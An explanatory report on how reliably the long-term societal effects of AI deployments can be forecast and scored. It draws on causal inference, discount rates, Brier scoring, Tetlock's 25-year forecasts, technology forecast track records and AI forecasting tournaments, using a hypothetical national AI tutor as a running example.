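# How reliably the long-term societal impacts of AI deployments can be predicted and scored

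## What it means to predict and score a long-term impact

Predicting the long-term impact of an AI system means trying to estimate how its release will change people's jobs, skills, relationships and institutions over decades. Developers can find out within days whether a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, but it takes far longer to find out whether a generation that grew up with the chatbot reasons better or worse than it would have without it.

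Some people want to act on estimates of long-term impacts anyway. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper for language processing researchers, calls for ways to measure how AI models change their users and societies over time, with the aim that developers will then optimise models against those measures. Other proposals would use impact estimates to decide whether a system may be released, or to make its developer pay for harm. Whether the estimates are good enough for these uses depends on what is being estimated and how the estimates could be checked.

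A hypothetical country puts an AI tutor, a chatbot that teaches mathematics and reading, into all its state schools. The education ministry wants to predict how the tutor will affect its pupils' earnings and reasoning skills 25 years later. This is a long-range forecast, meaning one that reaches ten or more years ahead. The figures are also invented, but the scale is realistic. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* reports that more than a million students and 100,000 teachers in Jordan have used an AI education assistant called Siraj.

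### The state of the world and the effect of an action

Suppose the ministry asks what its former pupils will earn at age 35. The answer "40,000 a year on average" is a state forecast, which describes what the world will be like. If the ministry asks how much the tutor will change those earnings, the answer "800 a year more" is an impact forecast, which describes the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. The researcher David Rhys Bernard draws this distinction in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a funding proposal on Manifund (superforecasters are people with excellent forecasting records). Bernard argues that impact forecasts matter more to people trying to improve the world, but almost all research on forecasting has studied state forecasts.

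An accurate forecast of average earnings does not imply an accurate forecast of the tutor's effect, or the reverse. Average earnings could be exactly 40,000 whether the tutor raised them by 800, had no effect, or lowered them by 800 while a mining boom made up the loss. A forecaster who predicted the tutor's effect exactly could still miss average earnings by thousands because of a recession in year 24.

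What would have happened without the tutor is the counterfactual, and nobody ever observes it. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. One of Holland's examples is close to the ministry's case: a fourth grader takes either a new year-long arithmetic programme or the standard one. Write Y(tutor) for a pupil's later earnings with the tutor, and Y(none) for the same pupil's earnings without it. The effect on that pupil is

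Y(tutor) − Y(none)

and the ministry can only ever observe one of the two numbers.

Holland describes two ways around the problem, both of which rest on untestable assumptions. The first is to assume that the thing under study stays the same between trials. People learn what a light switch does this way, by flicking it off and on and assuming that nothing else in the room has changed. This will not work for a pupil, who will be older at the second trial. The second is to estimate an average effect instead of an individual one, by subtracting the mean outcome among people who did not have the tutor from the mean among comparable people who did.

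Because the ministry gave the tutor to every school, even the average effect is hard to estimate. The ministry could compare its pupils with those who left school just before the tutor arrived, or with pupils in a neighbouring country. Either way, it must assume that the two groups would otherwise have fared alike through 25 years of other changes. Attribution, which means establishing how much of an observed outcome a particular cause produced, largely involves finding comparisons for which such an assumption is believable. Because long-term outcomes also take years to observe, researchers often measure proxies, such as test scores, in their place.

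Even in the short term, it is hard to tell how much of an outcome an AI deployment caused. *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (El Salvador in English, 2026) reports that 1,198 students in 171 public schools in the country's AI tutor pilot took PISA for Schools, a version of the international PISA test. Their results in reading, mathematics and science were comparable with the averages for Germany and Sweden. Measuring the tutors' effect on these results would require knowing what the same students would have scored without them. El Salvador's national average is no substitute, because officials picked the schools for their connectivity, infrastructure, teacher readiness and willingness to adopt the model (El Salvador in English, *Nayib Bukele*, 2026). Teacher attendance also rose, and separating its effect from that of the tutors would take a different experimental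 design (El Salvador in English, 2026). President Nayib Bukele, who is expanding the programme, has warned against crediting the results to the AI tutors alone.

Even a clean comparison may measure more than the effect of an AI tutor. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026) describes a project in Lima that gives about 4,500 secondary students an AI mathematics tutor and a career coach. Comparing these students with students who have neither would measure the combined effect of the tutor and the coach.

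Some decisions need no counterfactual at all. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with a policymaker in a drought who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. The umbrella decision requires only the chance of rain. The rain dance is worth paying for only if dancing causes rain. In their notation, a decision X₀ has a payoff π, which also depends on an outcome Y, and the value of changing the decision is

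dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

Calculating ∂π/∂X₀ requires a prediction of Y, since an umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, while calculating ∂Y/∂X₀ requires knowledge of cause and effect. The paper's real example of an umbrella problem is hip and knee replacement. The operation is worthwhile only if the patient lives long enough to enjoy it, so a good prediction of mortality can identify futile operations. If the ministry were deciding how many university places to build for the 2040s, a state forecast might be enough. Whether to adopt the tutor is a rain-dance question, because the ministry would be buying it to change Y.

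### The effect and its value

Even with a perfect impact forecast, the ministry would not have an impact score, meaning a single number or grade that sums up how good or bad the deployment's effects are. To produce one, somebody has to decide which outcomes count, how much weight each one gets, whose outcomes to include, and when to stop counting.

Two officials can agree on every forecast of the tutor's effects and still score it differently, and more data on those effects would not resolve their disagreement. For example, both might expect that at 35 the average former pupil will earn 600 a year more because of the tutor and score 2 points lower on a test of reasoning. If one official values a point of reasoning at 100 a year, the total is 600 − 200 = +400. If the other values it at 500, the total is 600 − 1,000 = −400.

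The average also doesn't show who gains. That 600 could mean that the richer half of pupils gain 1,600 on average while the poorer half lose 400. In that case, the total effect, counting only earnings, is negative for anyone who values an extra unit of income for the poorer half at more than four times one for the richer half.

An appraiser who counts distant effects usually applies a discount rate, an annual percentage that reduces the value of benefits and harms the later they arrive. In climate policy, lowering this rate by one percentage point can nearly triple the estimated damage from emissions. Cost of Carbon's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020: $120 at a discount rate of 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia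 University points out that economics alone cannot determine the right rate, because it depends on ethical judgments such as how much future generations matter.

In practice, a discount rate can combine ethical judgments with forecasts. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, uses a rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years, so a benefit of 1,000 arriving in 25 years counts as 423 today. Its *Green Book Discount Rate Review* divides the rate into three parts: half a percentage point for pure time preference, which is a preference for the present simply because it is the present, two points for expected growth in consumption per person, and one point for catastrophic risk. Growth is included on the reasoning that extra money matters less to richer people. The 0.5% reflects a value judgment, while the 2% is a forecast. An appraiser who rejected pure time preference would discount at 3% and count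 the 1,000 as 478. An appraiser who kept it but expected growth of only 1% would discount at 2.5% and count the 1,000 as 539. Someone who saw only these scores could not tell whether the appraisers disagreed about ethics or about the economy.

The 2026 edition of the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, treats value for money as a balanced judgement rather than a single headline metric, according to London Datastore's summary, *The Green Book 2026*. Officials also have to consider effects without a price, uncertainty, and who gains or loses. An impact score used to train or license an AI system has to combine all of these into one figure.

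### Scoring the forecaster

An impact score grades a deployment. Forecasting researchers also talk about scores, but theirs grade the forecaster. A standard one is the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − x)²

A forecast's score is (f − x)², where f is the probability given and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues give the arithmetic in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. A forecaster who puts 0.9 on an event scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

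Forecasters also get their best expected score under this formula by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if they report 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 if they report 100%.

Computing x, though, requires knowing what happened. Tax records can show whether "average earnings at 35 will pass 40,000" came true. "The tutor will raise earnings by at least 2%" is harder to check, because the outcome is itself an estimate that depends on what people would have earned without the tutor. If that estimate is wrong, a good forecaster can receive a poor score.

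A forecaster's average Brier score combines two distinct abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 20% chance, about a fifth of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not.

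It is possible to have excellent calibration and no discrimination whatever. All it takes is to repeat the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. Tetlock and colleagues had 42 questions about whether a given country or group would openly declare itself a nuclear power within 25 years, and for five of them the answer turned out to be yes, a base rate of 12%. A forecaster who somehow knew that figure in advance and gave 12% every time would have had perfect calibration and a Brier score of about 0.105. That looks respectable next to 0.25, yet the forecaster would have rated Sweden as likely as Pakistan. On their 40 questions about borders and secession, nine changes occurred (23%), and the same trick would have scored about 0.174. The forecaster knows no more in one case than in the other. Rarer events simply produce lower scores, as one standard way of splitting up the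 average Brier score makes plain:

Brier score = calibration error + base rate × (1 − base rate) − resolution

Resolution measures discrimination. It grows as the events a forecaster calls likely and the events they call unlikely happen at increasingly different rates. A forecaster who only repeats the correct base rate has zero calibration error and zero resolution, so their score equals the middle term.

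Suppose the ministry is choosing among ten rival tutors, two of which will damage adult reasoning. One adviser gives each tutor a 20% chance of doing damage. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.16, but they don't help the ministry choose between tutors. A second adviser gives the two harmful tutors a 60% chance and the other eight 10%. These forecasts are badly calibrated, because the true rates of damage in the two groups are 100% and 0%, yet the Brier score improves to 0.04 and the ministry can tell which two tutors to avoid. The 20% base rate would still help the ministry decide whether the risk is high enough to buy no tutor at all.

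### What each use demands

Developers train an AI model by giving it feedback on its outputs, so training on long-term impact needs a signal for each output. For example, a tutoring model would need a signal for whether giving a stuck pupil a hint or the full answer leads to better reasoning at age 35. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that produces roughly this type of signal. A language model generates chains of events that might follow in society from a piece of AI advice. It labels each event by likelihood, severity and timing, identifies the groups it would affect, and describes their likely concerns. A model then rewrites the advice using this feedback, and further training makes such rewritten answers more probable. The timing labels stand for days, months or years, so an effect after three years and an effect after 25 get the same label.

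A training signal can be quite noisy on any single reply and still be useful, because random errors tend to cancel over thousands of examples. But the model learns errors that are consistently in the same direction, because those don't cancel.

A deployment decision requires ranking the options: this tutor, a rival tutor, more human teachers, or no change. The forecasts can get the size of every effect wrong as long as the order is right. If they overstate both tutors' effects on earnings by three percentage points, the ministry will still pick the better tutor, but it may wrongly prefer that tutor to hiring teachers, whose effect the forecasts did not overstate.

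Holding a developer liable requires proof that its system caused a particular harm. Suppose a former pupil, now 35, sues the developer of an AI tutor because it left her unable to reason through problems on her own. Holland distinguishes measuring the effects of causes from finding the causes of a given effect, and concentrates on the first because statistics has more to contribute there. Her claim is of the second kind. If studies found an average loss of 2 points, every pupil may have lost 2 points, or a tenth of them may have lost 20 and the rest nothing, so the average alone doesn't show that the tutor harmed her.

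An estimate can therefore be accurate enough for one of these three purposes but not for the others. If the ministry knew that the tutor lowers adult reasoning by 2 points on average, give or take 1, and that an otherwise identical rival had no such effect, it could safely choose the rival. But the developer would still not know which of the tutor's replies to change, and the former pupil would not know whether the tutor had lowered her own reasoning.

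## How forecasts made ten or more years ahead have turned out

People have published long-range forecasts for decades, but researchers can grade few of them. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for past forecasts that might show how far Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation now called Coefficient Giving, could rely on its own. The main finding was that it is difficult to learn much from past forecasts.

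Many of the forecasts are too vague to mark right or wrong. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 is precise enough to check. Even a precise forecast can be hard to score if the data is poor. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources researchers found for the true figure disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

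Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether someone who was right half the time was well calibrated or badly overconfident. There is also usually no baseline, such as a poll of educated people from the same year or a simple extrapolation of the trend, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard, because most exercises had no plan for checking the answers. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises ever checked them.

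A better test would be to ask forecasters precise questions, collect their probabilities and wait for the outcomes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock started one in 1988, as a sideline to his research on shorter forecasts.

### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

In 1988 and again in 1997, Tetlock asked people how likely certain events were within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues could not score all the forecasts until 2022, when the last deadline passed. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups answered the questions about nuclear weapons mentioned earlier, for 21 countries or groups each time. A declaration counted only if a test explosion backed it up. The 1997 group also answered the 40 questions about borders and secession. People who had worked or written on a topic counted as experts on it. In 1988, four of the 13 were experts on nuclear weapons.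 In 1997, eleven of the 34 were experts on nuclear weapons and nine on borders. The rest were well-educated generalists.

The table shows the average Brier scores that Tetlock and colleagues calculated (lower is better). It includes scores for two mechanical strategies, always answering 0% and always answering the base rate.

| Topic and horizon | Base rate | Always 0% | Always the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
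|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all three horizons, the nuclear experts averaged 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. On borders, experts averaged 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, so expertise made no real difference. At 10 and 25 years, both groups did better than the base rate on both topics, even though nobody could have known the base rates in advance.

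The nuclear experts were better mainly at distinguishing countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons from those that did not. At 25 years, they had given the first group an average chance of 72% and the second 9%, while non-experts had given 52% and 13%. The experts' high forecasts were also more reliable, as events they gave a chance above 50% failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. The border experts were much less able at 25 years to distinguish changes that happened from those that did not, giving them average chances of 37% and 14%.

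Forecasts about borders and nuclear weapons became less accurate the further ahead they were made. Each extra year added about 0.005 to the Brier score, a measure of error, for borders and 0.002 for nuclear weapons. Averaging several people's forecasts reduced the error, most of all for forecasts made 25 years ahead.

All of this rests on very little data. The five "yes" answers on nuclear weapons at 25 years come from three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea each count twice, once for 1988 and once for 1997. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought a risk was 3% had to write 0%. Zeros made up 65% of all answers. Tetlock had also deliberately picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of doing well, so good scores on these questions are weak evidence of how well people could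 forecast subjects that weren't picked this way.

Another problem is that each forecast can be checked against only one course of history. In 1997, Tetlock also asked for the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, nuclear experts put it at 5% within ten years and non-experts at 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If somebody had used one in those ten years, the experts would have scored worse, at about 0.85 against the non-experts' 0.73 (lower is better). We can't tell from the scores whether the experts understood the risk better or the world was lucky.

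The Brier score is also poorly suited to judging forecasts of rare disasters. Someone who gave a disaster a 1% chance scores 0.98 if it happens, not much worse than the 0.81 of someone who gave it 10%. For extreme events, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under this rule, the forecaster who said 1% would score 4.6, twice as bad as the 2.3 of the one who said 10%.

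### How a small yearly risk adds up

A person's 25-year forecast should fit with their forecast for five years. Suppose an event has the same chance f of happening in every period, whatever happened in the periods before. The chance of getting through one period without it is 1 − f, the chance of getting through T periods is (1 − f) multiplied by itself T times, and the chance that the event happens at least once is therefore

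P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, the chance of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. Adding up the yearly risks overestimates this at 100%, while averaging them greatly underestimates it at 1%.

By the same formula, a forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance of happening within five years should give it 36% for ten years and 67% for 25. Tetlock's forecasters raised their estimates as the horizon grew, and the formula described their answers better than simple addition did. But most of those who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula and were also the more accurate group.

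The same arithmetic applies to the education ministry with the AI tutor. If there is a 2% chance each year that the tutor's developer shuts the service down, the chance of a shutdown within 25 years is about 40%. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but a developer that is losing money may be much more likely to close in year three than in year 20.

### Radical scepticism and moderate meliorism

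Tetlock and colleagues framed their study as a contest between two views of long-range political forecasting. Radical sceptics think it is futile because tiny accidents can change the course of history and nobody can detect them in time. They attribute any good long-range record to luck. Moderate meliorists think that some systems tend to settle back after a shock, which keeps certain topics predictable for decades, and that some people are better than others at forecasting them.

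Sceptics can point out that expertise did not improve forecasts about borders, that the period was fairly calm, and that Tetlock chose the questions to be forecastable. They can also argue that the experts may have done well only on easy cases, since any newspaper reader in 1997 could have ruled out Sweden and Brazil as future nuclear powers. But the experts stayed ahead when Tetlock and colleagues counted only the three countries that did declare weapons as hard cases, when they added Iran, and when they then added Iraq, Syria and Libya.

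Meliorists have to explain why the border forecasts did worse than the nuclear ones. Rushed conditions are a weak explanation, because all the experts worked under them, including the nuclear experts. A more plausible explanation is that specialists understand the engineering behind a bomb well, while no comparable body of knowledge exists about when a region will break away. Meliorists still have to show that the science of secession really is less developed than that of bomb-building.

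Since each side can explain away almost any result, the researchers suggest that both sides place bets before the next study. Sceptics might bet that beyond five years expertise has an effect of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and meliorists that it has an effect of 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The effect on the nuclear forecasts was 0.4, which is four standard deviations from the sceptics' bet and 1.3 from the meliorists'. The border experts did very slightly worse than the non-experts, which fits the sceptics' view better.

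The nuclear result is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead. But two topics, one predictable and one not, are too few to show how common predictable topics are.

### Economic averages

Economic statistics allow a larger test because the records go back to the 19th century, so researchers can make forecasts using only the data up to a past date and compare them with what happened later. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2026) tested six statistical models on ten variables, including economic growth, inflation and interest rates, and found reasonably well-calibrated models for horizons of 10 and 25 years.

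Lunsford and West's 2024 version of the paper also tests forecasts up to 50 years ahead, using 136 series that each follow one variable in one country for roughly 150 years. The researchers gave a model the first 48 years of data, for example 1871 to 1918, and had it forecast the average for the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They then moved forward a year and repeated this until the data ran out. Each forecast was a range that should contain the true average 68% of the time.

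Growth and inflation tend to return to a long-run average, and a model that assumes they move part of the way back each year did well on such variables. In the median case, its ranges contained the true value 70% of the time at 10 years, 66% at 25 years and 54% at 50 years. Interest rates drift more, and the best model for variables like these was a random walk, which takes the current value as its best guess and widens the range as the horizon grows. In the median case, its ranges contained the true value 70% of the time at 10 years and 72% at 25 years, but the 25-year results varied widely between series, with half falling between 39% and 84%. At 50 years, Lunsford and West found no well-calibrated model for either kind of variable.

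The good results are limited evidence for three reasons. After the first 48 years, a country's record contains only four 25-year periods that don't overlap, and only two 50-year ones. The forecasts are also for averages over a whole period. Average growth from 2021 to 2045 is easier to forecast than growth in 2045 alone, because booms and recessions partly cancel out. Finally, Lunsford and West learned which model suited which variable by comparing the results, which a forecaster in 1918 could not have done.

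A model can also reach its target by giving very wide ranges. When Lunsford and West used the random walk for variables such as growth and inflation, its 25-year ranges contained the true value 98% of the time in the median case. They were also about 14 times as wide as those of the simplest model, which assumes that each year varies independently around the past average. To weigh width against misses, the researchers used the Winkler score, for which lower is again better:

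Winkler score = width of the range + 6.25 × distance by which the true value falls outside it

The 6.25 applies to 68% ranges. On this measure, the random walk did about five times as badly as the simplest model.

Even a well-calibrated range from a suitable model may be too wide to guide a choice. NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2022) gives 68% ranges for the United States from 2021 to 2045, taken from an earlier version of Lunsford and West's work. The range is 0.7% to 2.3% a year for average growth and −0.4% to 5.1% for inflation. Over 25 years, the average person would become about 19% richer at the lower growth rate and about 77% richer at the higher one. Prices would end up a tenth lower at the bottom of the inflation range and about three and a half times as high at the top. Even if the ranges are well calibrated, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that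 the actual figure falls outside any given one.

Suppose an education ministry is deciding whether to build a university with 20,000 places, and it has a forecast that demand will grow by 5,000 to 60,000 students by 2045. Even if the forecast came from a perfectly calibrated model, the ministry wouldn't know whether the places would be filled. It could decide if the whole range were above 20,000, such as 30,000 to 60,000, or below it, such as 5,000 to 15,000.

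### Technologies

The record for technology forecasts looks very good or very bad depending on what counts as a success. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found a good record for 81 forecasts from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. The forecasts came from five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated how far each forecast had come true on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

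Several choices made these forecasts more likely to be scored as correct. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to judge. If a source said a technology might arrive provided some line of research succeeded, they shortened this to say that it would arrive, so the scores do not reflect how sure the forecaster was. They also counted a forecast as true if one working system had passed its tests anywhere in the world, even if no army had adopted it. They did not count technologies that appeared without anyone having predicted them, so a forecaster could have missed every important weapon of 2020 and still scored well. They call this a far more profound limitation than the problems of judging.

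A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti summarise, found a much lower success rate. Only 14% of its forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded, against 38–39% for shorter ones. But the study counted a forecast as a success only if the technology arrived within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year. A device predicted in 1980 for 2000 had to appear between 1994 and 2006. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, it would have passed if it appeared any time before the deadline, however early. Some of the gap between 76% and 14% must come from this difference in rules, but nobody has measured how much by scoring both sets of forecasts the same way.

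Commercial success is a tougher test. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* follows up 40 technologies that *MIT Technology Review* had predicted would be breakthroughs. After 10 to 15 years, four had passed $10 billion in sales, a high bar that a useful technology could easily miss. Still, forecasting a technology's effects on society requires predicting how widely people will use it as well as whether it will exist. For example, an AI tutor that works perfectly has no effect on students' later earnings until schools adopt it.

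Forecasters have also been overconfident. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they called very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, reports that a panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of them accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this ambiguous wording to mean that they expected about that many to come true. If he is right, they expected about twice as many to come true as the panel judged accurate.

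### The dispute over futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, and the programmer Dan Luu have disagreed about whether a hit rate of about half is good or bad. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky (2022) wanted to grade people who had thought about the future but were not famous for getting it right. He asked the research firm Arb to search non-fiction by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions about technology and its effects. Most of the predictions that Arb could judge looked at least 30 years ahead. Leaving out the ambiguous ones, Asimov got 23 of 52 right (44%), Clarke 129 of 277 (47%) and Heinlein 19 of 60 (32%).

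Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from what people expected at the time. Of the difficult predictions, Asimov got 10 of 21 right, Clarke 14 of 24 and Heinlein 1 of 17. In 1964, Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition in the works. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky finds the record mediocre but far from hopeless, especially for casual predictions by fiction writers.

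Luu disagrees with Karnofsky. *Dan Luu: Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (Linch, 2022) summarises his argument that the record of futurists is quite bad overall, and that this counts against present-day attempts to forecast the distant future. The two also report different accuracy for the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Luu checked a list of Kurzweil's predictions that an admirer had called 86% accurate, and put the figure at 7%. Karnofsky cites other graders, who assessed predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. They found that his predictions about 2009 were right about as often as wrong, but that his wrong predictions about 2019 outnumbered the right ones by almost three to one.

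Karnofsky acknowledges that there is no clear benchmark for a good hit rate, and relies on how surprising the correct predictions look. This may be enough to argue, as Karnofsky does, that people should take forecasts about advanced AI seriously. But a ministry choosing between policies has to know in advance which half of the predictions to believe. Arb did not try to establish how confident the writers were, so its hit rates can't show whether the writers knew which of their predictions were likely to be right.

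### Social change

Fewer people have scored forecasts about society. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 study that listed 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin for each would do that well about one time in 20, so the forecasters probably had some skill, but 18 predictions are too few to measure how much.

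In a larger study covering a much shorter period, *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), Grossmann and colleagues asked teams of social scientists to forecast measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, month by month for a year. On average, the teams were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as one that repeats the historical average, or than the combined forecasts of members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, used simpler models and worked from past data. Social scientists who were no more accurate than a historical average over 12 months would probably not be more accurate than one over 25 years.

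### Where forecasts held up

The more accurate forecasts are mostly about things that change slowly or follow a steady trend. Kahn and Wiener wrote in 1967 that broad long-term trends are much easier to project than sequences of unique events. Their own forecasts fit this pattern. According to Kott and Perconti, about 80% of those on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Richard Albright, who ran the assessment, suggested that computing was already improving and getting cheaper at a steady rate by 1967, so forecasters only had to assume that this would continue. The trend did continue, although its steadiness in 1967 did not guarantee that it would last until 1997.

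Long-range forecasts are also more likely to be accurate when the outcome has few causes and those causes stay the same. Tetlock and colleagues think that four questions might be enough to reproduce the nuclear experts' forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its survival is under threat, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions, military strikes or economic help could persuade it to stop. One forecaster who reasoned along these lines in 1997 said that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

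The third condition is a known and stable base rate. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when the rate of change is unstable, for example during a sudden wave of border changes. Forecasters who stick closely to past frequencies would then be among those who lose the most accuracy.

Nobody has tested these conditions directly. They come from comparing a handful of topics after the outcomes were known, so there may be exceptions in both directions. Still, they suggest which of the education ministry's forecasts to trust more. The ministry can estimate fairly well how many 18-year-olds the country will have in 15 years, because they have already been born and child death rates change slowly. But it has no earlier generation from which to take a base rate for the reasoning skills of adults who learned from an AI tutor.

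## How forecasts about AI have turned out so far

Nobody can yet grade forecasts made decades ahead about today's AI systems, because the systems are only a few years old. The forecasts that have come due looked one to three years ahead, and most were about what AI would be able to do rather than how it would affect people. Forecasts for 2040 and later remain open, but some of the forecasters have answered the same questions again, which gives an idea of how stable their views are.

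### A tournament from 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts on particular risks, answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and other threats. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the organisers graded the forecasts on them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

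Participants underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave to four results that occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three are language models' scores on standard tests.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
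| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These forecasts were badly wrong, but the four errors probably weren't independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, and anyone who didn't foresee that was likely to get all four questions wrong.

The same people made the opposite error on climate technology, expecting too much progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 320,000 from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. So no simple correction, such as always expecting more progress,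 would have improved both sets of forecasts.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

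The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The accurate and inaccurate participants held much the same range of long-term views, so giving more weight to those who have been right recently would hardly change the overall forecast. Such weighting could have helped governments, because nobody can grade a forecast for 2100 today. If the most accurate quarter of participants had put some risk at 1% and the least accurate quarter at 10%, a government would have had a reason to lean towards 1%. As it is, an education ministry whose advisers disagree about adult reasoning in 2050 can't resolve the disagreement by checking whose forecasts for 2025 were right.

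The participants with better short-run records may still prove more accurate about 2100, but those records are no better on one side of the present disagreement than on the other. Another batch of XPT questions comes due in 2030 and will allow a first test over eight years.

### Forecasts of how much AI will matter

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly since June 2025. One question, on AI's overall effect on society, uses the statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by how much they changed society. Level 7 is for a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; Level 8 is for a technology of the century, such as electricity; and Level 9 is for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is for changes on the scale of the rise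 of humans. Panellists divide 100% among the levels to show how likely they think AI is to be at each one in 2040.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average answers from April and May 2026. The first row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other three.

| Level of AI's impact by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
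|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | 11% | 8.5% |

LEAP had asked the same question nine months earlier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, though one level is a large difference, equal to the gap between credit cards and electricity.

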